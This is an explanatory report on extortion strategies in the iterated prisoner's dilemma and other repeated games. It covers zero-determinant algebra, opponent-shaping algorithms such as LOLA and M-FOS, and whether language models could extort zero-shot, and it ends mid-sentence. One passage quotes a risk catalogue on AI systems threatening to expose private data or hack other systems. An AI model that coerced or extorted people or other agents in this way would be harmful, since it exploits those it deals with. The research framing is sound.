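# Extortion strategies in repeated general-sum games, and whether language models can produce them zero-shot

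## What is a repeated general-sum game, and what counts as extortion in one?

In a repeated game, a player extorts by making cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of what cooperation brings. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, derived such strategies mathematically for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair split in that game. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, reported a learning algorithm that arrived at the same kind of play by training against other learners. Language models increasingly act as agents that deal with people and with one another, which raises the question of whether a language model would extort without being trained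 to.

### Games in which interests partly coincide

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Games like this, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are called zero-sum. Extortion as defined above is impossible in them because cooperation produces no joint gain to divide.

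A general-sum game here means one in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so the total payoff depends on what they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives roads shared by human and automated drivers, and climate negotiations, as examples. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the co-player (the other player, whether rival or partner) will do. The table gives the player's payoff first and the co-player's second.

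| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). Press and Dyson call these values conventional. Some papers use years in prison instead, which makes the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3, but the structure is the same.

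Two inequalities make this a dilemma. Because T > R > P > S, a player scores more by defecting, whether the co-player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The second inequality, 2R > T + S, ensures that mutual cooperation also earns more than taking turns at defecting, which would average 2.5 points per round for each player.

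### What repetition changes

The game becomes the iterated prisoner's dilemma when the same two players play it repeatedly and see each other's past moves. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of cooperating in the next round for every possible history of moves. The simplest policy, always defect, ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

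Tit-for-tat and always defect are both memory-one strategies, meaning that the chance of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes (both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the player defected, both defected), so four probabilities and an opening move describe the whole strategy. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) in that order, and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). The extortion strategies in Press and Dyson's paper include probabilities between 0 and 1, which leave some moves to chance.

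Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. If a tit-for-tat player meets one who always defects, the defector earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while the tit-for-tat player earns 9. The defector outscores its opponent but earns less than half of the 30 points it could have earned by cooperating in every round.

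Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation if both players know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Since that defection is certain, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that mutual defection is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) in a single game or one of known length, and that cooperative solutions become feasible when the players cannot anticipate how long the game will last.

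Suppose each round has a nine-in-ten chance of being followed by another, which makes ten rounds on average, and the co-player plays tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation then earns 30 points in expectation, constant defection earns 14, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26. With these payoffs, cooperating remains the best reply to tit-for-tat as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three. Both players always defecting is still an equilibrium, so repetition permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. Repetition also does not determine how the players divide the gains from cooperation, and extortion exploits this.

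### Co-players that adapt

Real players change their strategies over time. Lu and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it improves its own payoff while treating the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Between episodes (complete runs of the repeated game), such an agent shifts its policy slightly in the direction that would have raised its payoff against the co-player's current policy. It does not consider that the co-player may be choosing its policy to steer those shifts. Two naive learners playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma typically end up in mutual defection. A more far-sighted player can use a meta-policy, a rule for choosing its policy for each episode based on how the co-player is changing.

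Language models can also adapt through in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to what it has seen in its input without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with models much smaller than commercial chatbots. They trained a model against randomly drawn memory-one players in episodes of 100 rounds, without telling it which player it was facing. The trained model inferred the co-player's strategy from the moves and shifted to the best reply within a single episode. Weis and colleagues treat this fast adaptation as a stand-in for naive learning. If they are right, a language model that reads the history of a game could be extorted as well as extort others.

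### Three meanings of extortion

Writers on the subject use "extortion" for several kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

**Extortion in the strict sense** means forcing an unequal split of the gains over mutual defection. Press and Dyson's extorter uses a policy that fixes its own gain at a multiple of the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. This multiple, the extortion factor χ, is greater than one. With χ = 3, a co-player that always cooperates averages about 1.91 points and the extorter about 3.73. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so their gains are about 0.91 and 2.73, a ratio of one to three. If the co-player always defects, both average 1 point. All other ways of playing give results between these two, so the co-player cannot raise its own score without raising the extorter's by three times as much.

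The players do not communicate with words. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the extorter in the version that Lu and colleagues' algorithm learned responds to defection with defection and usually, but not always, responds to cooperation with cooperation. Its surplus comes from the occasional unprovoked defection. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with χ = 1. It also ties the two players' payoffs together, but at an equal rate.

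*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the strict definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, so a player who behaves much like an extorter can still fail to meet it.

**An extorting threat** is a demand backed by a promise to harm the other party if it refuses. Suppose a software agent that controls a shared network tells another firm's agent to hand over 40 of its 100 credits, and threatens otherwise to cut the connection, which would cost the firm 60. If the firm believes the threat, it does better to pay, because it keeps 60 credits instead of 40. *Coercion and Extortion*, an entry in the online AI risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, quotes two possibilities of this kind: an AI system might threaten to reveal private information extracted by surveillance tools,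 or to hack another system and so limit its resources.

A firm that pays is worse off than if the threatening agent had left it alone. A player under strict extortion, by contrast, gains from the relationship in a limited sense, because it gets more than the 1 point of mutual defection, though less than the 3 points of fair cooperation.

**Exploitation**, the broadest term, covers any play that profits at the co-player's expense, including play that leaves the co-player worse off than mutual defection would. For example, a player who always defects against one who always cooperates collects 5 points per round while the other gets nothing. The victim could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so this exploitation lasts only until the victim responds. Strict extortion and extorting threats are both exploitation, but much exploitation is neither. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes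 a case of learned exploitation in which a naive learner ended up below the mutual-defection payoff against Lu and colleagues' algorithm because it updated too slowly to reach the best reply in time.

In strict extortion, threats and plain exploitation, one player profits from how the other responds or fails to respond. The first two work on a victim that follows its own interest, because giving in earns it more than refusing, while plain exploitation works on a victim that doesn't follow its interest or does so too late. A high score against a weak opponent therefore doesn't prove extortion, and a test has to measure what the co-player would have earned by refusing.

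Refusal also tends to hurt the extorter. In the example with χ = 3, if the co-player switches to constant defection, it loses 0.91 points per round and the extorter loses 2.73. Press and Dyson therefore compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The comparison holds only if the co-player understands that the extorter might change strategy in response to refusal.

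The categories can overlap. A player might announce, "Cooperate every round. I will defect every third round, and if you ever defect, I will defect forever." If the co-player complies, they average 2 points a round and the speaker averages about 3.67. Refusal leads to 1 point each, so the co-player does better by complying. This is an extorting threat, and its result looks much like strict extortion, but it doesn't enforce a fixed ratio. If the co-player defected once and then went back to cooperating, the speaker would get 5 points a round and the co-player 0.

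### The question for language models

Extortion can also occur in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson note that strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs exist algebraically in every repeated game with two players and two actions, although in some games they would require impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1. McAvoy (2025) extends the idea to games whose environment changes during play.

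Extortion looks quite different from game to game. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues use, both get 0 if both swerve, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves wins 1 while the other loses 1, and a crash costs each of them 100. If one driver always goes straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. Measured from the crash payoff, their gains are then 101 and 99, so always going straight satisfies the strict definition of extortion with χ of about 1.02. That factor is close to fair, even though one driver wins 1 and the other loses 1. Comparing extortion factors across games therefore tells us little.

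There are two main ways to use a language model as a policy. The first is to have it choose one move at a time. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) prompts the model to cooperate or defect in each round and supplies the earlier rounds as messages. The paper warns that a prompt praising defection would probably bias the data heavily. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states that there will be ten rounds. In theory, knowing the length of the game removes the basis for cooperation between two perfectly rational players, and with it the basis for extortion. The second way is to ask the model for a whole strategy at once, as Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*.

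In this report, zero-shot means that the model has had no training on the game or the co-players and that its prompt contains no worked examples. The training data may still include game theory. If it covers a large part of the public internet, it very likely includes descriptions of tit-for-tat and may include Press and Dyson's formulas. How much this prior exposure should count against a result depends on the evidence, which can be stronger or weaker.

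The question is whether a language model, given only the rules of a game and the moves so far, could play so that its co-player's best reply is to cooperate while the model keeps the larger share. A full answer would cover play against fixed strategies, learners, other language models and people, in chicken and other games as well as the prisoner's dilemma. A model might be able to play this way when told to maximise its score but never do so without that instruction, so ability and inclination are separate questions.

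Results from other learning systems do not settle whether language models can extort. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says it is unclear how far earlier research on multi-agent learning applies to language models, which are far larger and learn mostly from text that people wrote. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, likewise start from the open question of whether such agents can influence how others learn and behave through interaction alone. In a cooperation contest reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some agents did well in particular scenarios, but few carried their skill over to environments with a different structure. Those agents were looking for mutual gain, which an extorter would also have to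 find while securing most of it for itself.

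## How can one player force an unequal split on the other?

An extorter in the iterated prisoner's dilemma needs only four well-chosen probabilities, which it never has to adjust to the co-player. Press and Dyson found such strategies by writing the players' long-run payoffs as determinants, which are single numbers computed from square grids of numbers. One player alone can make a particular determinant equal zero, which forces a fixed relationship between the two payoffs. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a shorter proof that uses no determinants and makes it easier to see why the co-player cannot escape this relationship.

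### A chain of four states

X is the extorter and Y is the co-player. Each outcome lists X's move first, so CD means that X cooperated and Y defected. X cooperates with probability p1 after CC, p2 after CD, p3 after DC and p4 after DD, and Y cooperates with probabilities q1 to q4 after the same four outcomes. After CC, the next round is CC with probability p1q1, CD with probability p1(1 − q1), DC with probability (1 − p1)q1, and DD with probability (1 − p1)(1 − q1). The other three outcomes work the same way. The probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the current one, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain.

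Over a long game, the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD usually settle to fixed values, v1 to v4. Another round of play then leaves the shares unchanged, so the share of CC rounds equals the total flow into CC from all four outcomes, and likewise for CD, DC and DD. These equations determine the shares up to a common factor. With the conventional payoffs, X's long-run average sX is 3v1 + 0v2 + 5v3 + 1v4, and Y's average sY is 3v1 + 5v2 + 0v3 + 1v4.

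Press and Dyson used Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of linear equations through determinants, rather than solving for the shares directly. The rule implies that for any four weights f1 to f4, the sum f1v1 + f2v2 + f3v3 + f4v4 is proportional to D(f), the determinant of the following grid.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
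| **CD** | p2q2 | p2 − 1 | q2 | f2 |
| **DC** | p3q3 | p3 | q3 − 1 | f3 |
| **DD** | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

Adding one column of a grid to another leaves the determinant unchanged, and Press and Dyson used this to simplify columns 2 and 3. Column 2 originally held the chances of moving to CD, which depend on both players. Adding column 1, the chances of moving to CC, gives the total chance that X cooperates, and Y's probabilities drop out. Adding column 1 to column 3 likewise leaves only Y's probabilities.

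X's payoff is the determinant with X's four payoffs in the last column, divided by the determinant with four ones there, which removes the common factor. This gives sX = D(3, 0, 5, 1) / D(1, 1, 1, 1) for X and sY = D(3, 5, 0, 1) / D(1, 1, 1, 1) for Y.

### The column that one player controls

Because the payoffs appear only in the last column, αsX + βsY + γ is also a ratio of determinants for any numbers α, β and γ. The denominator is D(1, 1, 1, 1), and the last column of the numerator is α times X's payoffs plus β times Y's payoffs plus γ.

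A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are identical, and X alone sets column 2. If X chooses p1 to p4 so that column 2 matches the last column, the determinant is zero and αsX + βsY + γ = 0, whatever Y's probabilities are. Press and Dyson therefore call these zero-determinant strategies.

McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, describe the effect geometrically. For most fixed strategies of X, the pairs of average payoffs that Y could bring about fill a two-dimensional region when plotted. If X uses a zero-determinant strategy, all the pairs lie on one line, so Y can only choose a point on that line.

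In these terms, strict extortion is the line sX − P = χ(sY − P). Matching column 2 to this relation gives four equations, one for each outcome, and with the conventional payoffs their solution is:

- p1 = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1)
- p2 = 1 − φ(4χ + 1)
- p3 = φ(χ + 4)
- p4 = 0

The scale parameter φ sets how strongly X reacts to the last round. It does not affect the line, but it must be above 0 and at most 1/(4χ + 1), or some of the probabilities become impossible. For all values of χ and φ, p4 is zero, which means an extorter never cooperates after mutual defection. A co-player that always defects therefore ends up with 1 point per round.

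### A worked example with χ = 3

With χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half that, 1/26. The table shows how the four probabilities are calculated. "Imbalance" is three times Y's gain minus X's gain, with both gains measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. X wants the imbalance to average zero.

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | Imbalance | X's chance of cooperating next |
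|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **CD** | −1 | 4 | 13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **DC** | 4 | −1 | −7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating, X takes its own last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and subtracts the imbalance divided by 26. X therefore becomes less likely to cooperate if the last round favoured Y relative to the three-to-one target, and more likely if it favoured X.

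The proof by Hilbe and colleagues follows from this rule. Each round changes X's expected chance of cooperating by −1/26 of that round's expected imbalance. These changes add up to the difference between X's chance of cooperating at the end of the game and at the start, which is at most 1 in either direction. The expected total imbalance therefore stays within 26 points of zero, however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, that is at most 0.026 points per round, and the average approaches zero as the game gets longer.

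The three-to-one relation holds however Y chooses its moves, even if Y remembers the last thousand rounds or changes its strategy every round. Press and Dyson prove both points in appendices to their paper. They write that a co-player's use of older history looks like a peculiar random number generator to a player that remembers only one round.

A direct calculation confirms the numbers for a co-player that always cooperates. Only CC and DC can then occur. X switches from CC to DC with probability 2/13 (4/26) and back with probability 7/26. In the long run, the switches in each direction balance, so 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains are 30/11 and 10/11.

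The ratio is the same when the co-player ignores the game. If Y flips a fair coin each round, X ends up cooperating in 7/24 of the rounds and averages about 2.56 points to Y's 1.52, for gains of 1.56 and 0.52. Against tit-for-tat, both players end up in permanent mutual defection, because tit-for-tat forces equal gains, the extorter forces a ratio of three to one, and only zero gains satisfy both.

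### Why cooperating is the best reply

Press and Dyson state that both players' payoffs are highest when Y cooperates fully, and a short calculation proves it. Three times X's payoff plus twice Y's is 15 in every round in which Y cooperates (9 + 6 after CC, 15 + 0 after DC), 10 after CD and 5 after DD. In the long run, 3sX + 2sY is therefore at most 15, and it reaches 15 only if Y defects in a negligible share of rounds. X's strategy fixes sX at 3sY − 2. Substituting gives 11sY − 6 ≤ 15, so Y can average no more than 21/11, which is what it gets by always cooperating.

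The same steps with a general extortion factor χ reproduce Press and Dyson's formulas, in which Y scores at most (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) points and X (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Share of rounds in which X defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 47% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 56% |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 67% |

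X gains less and less from greater demands. Raising χ from 3 to 10 increases X's average score by 0.40 points, while Y's gain from cooperating falls from 0.91 points per round to 0.31. In the limit, this gain is zero, so Y has no incentive to cooperate.

### Generous and equalizing strategies

Extortion strategies belong to a larger family, which Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe with the equation κ − sX = χ(κ − sY), where the baseline κ can lie anywhere from P to R. At κ = P this is the extortion relation. At κ = R it describes generous strategies, under which the user bears the larger share of any shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff. Hilbe and colleagues call these strategies compliant and credit Stewart and Plotkin with drawing attention to them.

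Equalizing strategies are the limit of the same family as χ grows without bound. An equalizer fixes the co-player's average payoff at a chosen value between P and R, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson show that no player can fix its own average payoff this way.

The table compares one strategy of each kind with tit-for-tat. The generous strategy uses χ = 3, and the equalizer holds the co-player at 2 points. In each result, the first number is the average for the player using the strategy.

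| Strategy | Probabilities after CC, CD, DC, DD | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion** | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| **Equalizer** | 3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| **Generous** | 1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11 | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Constant cooperation is a best reply to the generous strategy, as it is to extortion, and it earns the co-player the full 3 points against a generous player. But if the co-player refuses to cooperate, the generous player takes most of the loss. The equalizer gives the co-player no reason to cooperate or to defect. An equalizer that changes the score it sets for the co-player over time can still steer a co-player that adapts. Press and Dyson suggest that such a player could tie the co-player's score to any property of the co-player's last 1,000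 moves, and so reward whatever behaviour it likes.

### What changes in short games

The derivation so far assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. If each round is instead followed by another with probability λ, each player's average can be defined as its expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds. An extorter must then open by defecting. If it opened by cooperating against a constant defector, the imbalance of 13 from the first round would never be offset, because mutual defection doesn't change it.

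Dimou and McAvoy calculate the smallest λ at which a player can enforce a given relation. For extortion with the conventional payoffs, this minimum is 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1). At χ = 3 it is 9/13, which means the game lasts 3.25 rounds on average.

That figure comes from comparing Y's two options in a round when X is about to cooperate. If Y defects, the imbalance rises by 13 at once. The relation has to hold whatever Y does, so the expected total must also rise by 13 if Y cooperates. Mutual cooperation adds only 4 points of imbalance per round, so that rise takes 13/4, or 3.25, rounds.

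Milder extortion requires a longer game. An extortion factor of 10 needs only 2.3 rounds on average, a factor of 2 needs 4.5, and a factor of 1.1 needs 27. Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit-for-tat can enforce exactly equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma only if the game never ends.

An extorter can get the full share set by χ even in the shortest game that allows extortion. With χ = 3 and λ = 9/13, it defects in the first round and then cooperates with probabilities 1, 0, 7/9 and 0. A constant cooperator still averages 21/11 points and the extorter 41/11. The extorter's surplus now comes entirely from defections at the start of the game, because it never defects again after the first round of mutual cooperation.

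In a game of fixed length, the first move can distort the ratio of the players' gains. If X opens with a defection and then uses the χ = 3 strategy from the worked example against a constant cooperator, the expected gains have a ratio of about 3.2 to one over 100 rounds. Over ten rounds the ratio is about 6.6 to one, because the opening defection has more weight in a shorter game. Estimating the extortion factor from a ten-round game would therefore give more than twice the true value.

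### What noise does

Exact extortion also requires X to carry out its moves without error. If X sometimes cooperates by mistake after mutual defection, a constant defector averages more than 1 point while X averages less, which breaks the relation for every χ above one. Misreading Y's moves has a similar effect, because X will sometimes mistake mutual defection for DC and cooperate. Y's mistakes make no difference, since the relation holds against any sequence of moves by Y.

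At χ = 3, rare mistakes by X leave Y's incentive to cooperate largely intact. If 1% of X's moves go wrong, Y earns 1.89 points by always cooperating and 1.08 by always defecting. Strong extortion is more fragile because it leaves Y so little reward for cooperating. With φ at the midpoint of its range, always cooperating beats always defecting only up to a χ of roughly 59, 9.6 and 3.7 at error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, respectively. Above these limits, the extortion fails because Y does better by always defecting.

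An extorter that knows its own error rate can restore an exact relation by raising the baseline κ. At a 5% error rate and χ = 3, the lowest baseline it can enforce rises from 1 to 1.325. If Y always cooperates, Y then averages 2.09 points and X averages 3.61, so the errors shift some of the surplus to Y. Raising the baseline moves the strategy towards the generous end of the family.

### Other games

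The algebra also works in other games, including those in which the players have different payoffs, but a player cannot enforce every relation in them. Under Dimou and McAvoy's general test, a player can enforce a relation if it has one action, or random mixture of actions, that never makes the imbalance negative and another that never makes it positive, whatever the co-player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and defection meet these conditions for every χ of at least one.

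In chicken, the test limits how high χ can be. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013), a bachelor's thesis, uses a version in which both drivers get 6 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. When Y goes straight, X can avoid a positive imbalance only by going straight too. If Y swerves, going straight gives X 3.5 times Y's gain over the crash payoff, so χ can be no higher than 3.5. In the version from the previous section, where a crash costs each driver 100, the limit is about 1.02.

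In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the victim may also be able to extort the extorter. Roemheld claims that this is possible when the payoff the victim can guarantee itself is higher than the payoff from the worst outcome in which both players make the same move. In this version, a driver can guarantee itself 2 points by swerving, which is more than the 0 from a crash.

In a stag hunt, a player can extort the other but gains nothing by it. With Roemheld's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, defecting gives 8 whatever the other does, and cooperating with a defector gives 0. An extorter with χ = 3 can hold a constant cooperator to about 8.57 points, but it averages 9.71, less than the 10 it would get by cooperating. Extortion is profitable in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting on a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

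The same principle applies when players have more actions, but the calculation is harder. Dimou and McAvoy analyse a donation game in which each player can give nothing, lose 1 to give the other 3, or lose 2.5 to give the other 4. An extorter in this game can respond to the co-player's last action alone. To enforce a factor of three, the chance of another round must be at least 23/29, which means an average of at least about 4.8 rounds. For larger games, they show that a computer can quickly check whether a relation is enforceable and construct a strategy for it. They also prove that a player who remembers only the co-player's last action and the probabilities with which they chose their own can enforce anything that a player with a longer memory can.

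In a stochastic game, the situation changes from round to round. In one of McAvoy and colleagues' examples, a red player and a blue player encounter a coin that alternates between the two colours. Either player gains b by picking up a coin, but taking one of the other player's colour reduces that player's payoff by c. Cooperating means picking up only coins of one's own colour, and if both players reach for the same coin, one of them gets it at random. With b = c = 4, the average payoffs are 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. McAvoy and colleagues propose an algorithm that lets a player find an enforcing strategy through experience, without solving for the right probabilities or coordinating with the co-player. They concentrate on enforcing equal payoffs, which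 gives a self-interested co-player a reason to raise both players' scores together.

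## What does it mean to extort an opponent that learns?

An extorter profits by changing how its co-player behaves. Against a co-player that never changes, the extorter could do at least as well by finding and playing the best reply. The table uses the χ = 3 strategy from the previous section, with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Co-player that never changes | Extorter's average | Average from the best reply |
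|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3.73 | 5 |
| **Flips a coin** | 2.56 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a co-player that always defects occasionally tries cooperating after mutual defection. Its payoff in that round falls from 1 to 0. But the extorter then cooperates with probability 7/26, and when it does, it keeps cooperating for two rounds on average while the co-player defects. This brings the co-player an extra 28/13 points on average, for a net gain of about 1.15. A learner that does more of whatever raised its payoff will therefore cooperate more often. Each attempt gains the extorter about 3.46 points on average, three times the co-player's net gain.

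If the extorter always defected, it would gain 4 points whenever the co-player happened to cooperate, but the co-player would lose 1 point each time and learn to stop. The extorter instead gives up about 0.54 points per attempt to make cooperation worth trying for the co-player, and it gets them back only if the co-player changes its policy. Extorting a learner therefore involves choosing which policy to show it, as well as which move to make in each round.

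### Waiting for the learner to give in

The simplest approach is to choose an extorting policy and keep it fixed. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a memory-one policy that stays fixed while its opponent learns. In each training cycle, a new learner with a random starting policy took 50 learning steps against it. The algorithm then adjusted the policy to raise its total payoff over all 50 steps. Because the total included the early steps, a policy scored well only if learners gave in to it quickly.

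Balaguer and colleagues tested this method on 12 symmetric games with two players and two actions. In 11 of them, the trained policy did as well as the best alternative they tried. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did clearly better than every alternative, including tit-for-tat and constant defection.

There is a limit to how much a fixed policy can extort from a learner that eventually finds its best reply. The experiments below use the prison-term payoffs, with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Any player can guarantee itself at least −2 per round by always defecting, so a best-responding victim never averages less. This limits the extorter to an average of −0.5 per round, which it would get by defecting in half of the rounds against a victim that always cooperates.

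A meta-policy, which sets a new policy for each episode as the co-player changes, can get past this limit while the learner lags behind. In some games, a player can't gain anything without one. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a learner will find the winning reply to any fixed policy except playing all three moves with equal probability.

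### LOLA: looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced opponent shaping, which means choosing one's play for its effect on how a learning co-player will change. A naive learner adjusts its policy θ1 to raise its payoff V1(θ1, θ2), treating the co-player's policy θ2 as fixed. A player using the paper's algorithm, LOLA, instead raises V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its payoff after the co-player's next learning step. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, so Δθ2 is the co-player's learning rate multiplied by the gradient of its payoff V2 with respect to θ2.

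The co-player's learning step depends on θ1, because the best way for it to improve depends on the strategy it faces. LOLA differentiates through this step, which adds a term to the usual gradient. The extra term measures how a change in θ1 would affect the LOLA player's payoff by changing what the co-player learns. A player in mutual defection may gain nothing immediately by becoming more willing to return cooperation, but the extra term can still push θ1 in that direction if the change would move the co-player towards cooperation on its next step.

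*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA players learn tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. But LOLA looks only a short way ahead, and it needs second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from sampled games. It also assumes a naive co-player, which is false when two LOLA players meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such players as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

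LOLA can also produce extortion if it looks further ahead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) varied the number of future learning steps that LOLA players took into account. Two LOLA players cooperated when they looked few steps ahead, but both scored poorly when they looked many steps ahead, even though neither always defected. They scored poorly because both played extortion strategies. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

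### M-FOS: an episode as a single step

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats the co-player's learning as part of a larger game, the meta-game. The table compares the meta-game with the ordinary game, which they call the inner game.

| | Inner game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | One round | One episode of the inner game |
| **State** | The outcome of the last round | Both players' policies in the last episode |
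| **Action** | Cooperate or defect | The policy for the next episode |
| **Reward** | The payoff from the round | The total payoff from the episode |

Training repeats the following loop:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode.
3. The co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. The meta-policy, a small neural network, takes the two policies just played and outputs M-FOS's next policy.
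5. After 100 episodes, which make up one meta-episode, an optimiser adjusts the network to raise M-FOS's total payoff over all of them.

A policy that loses points in one episode can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the co-player more cooperative in later ones. M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it does not need the equations behind the co-player's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, however, it received the co-player's exact probabilities of cooperating as input, and Lu and colleagues calculated expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves. This made its task easier than that of a player that has to infer the co-player's policy from the co-player's moves.

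Lu and colleagues paired each of four methods (M-FOS, a naive learner, LOLA and M-MAML) with itself and with each of the others. M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner. The table gives both players' average payoffs per round.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS and naive learner** | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| **M-FOS and LOLA** | −0.73 | −2.09 |
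| **M-FOS and M-MAML** | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| **LOLA and naive learner** | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **LOLA and M-MAML** | −1.04 | −1.15 |
| **M-MAML and naive learner** | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| **Two M-FOS players** | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| **Two LOLA players** | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| **Two M-MAML players** | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| **Two naive learners** | −1.98 | −1.98 |

M-FOS was the only method to score above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and it did so against every opponent except itself. These scores are averages over all 100 episodes, including those in which the co-player was still learning, so they don't directly measure extortion factors.

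Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers, a genetic algorithm and PPO (a reinforcement-learning method), and the table shows the better result they reported for each opponent. The choice of optimiser made a large difference against LOLA. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but with PPO the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

### Extorting an opponent that finds the best reply

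To test whether M-FOS was merely profiting from slow learning, Lu and colleagues let one opponent see M-FOS's next policy before each episode and take a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. When they plotted the two players' payoffs under M-FOS's learned policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would for an extortion strategy.

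The score gives a rough estimate of the extortion factor, assuming that the opponent always cooperated:

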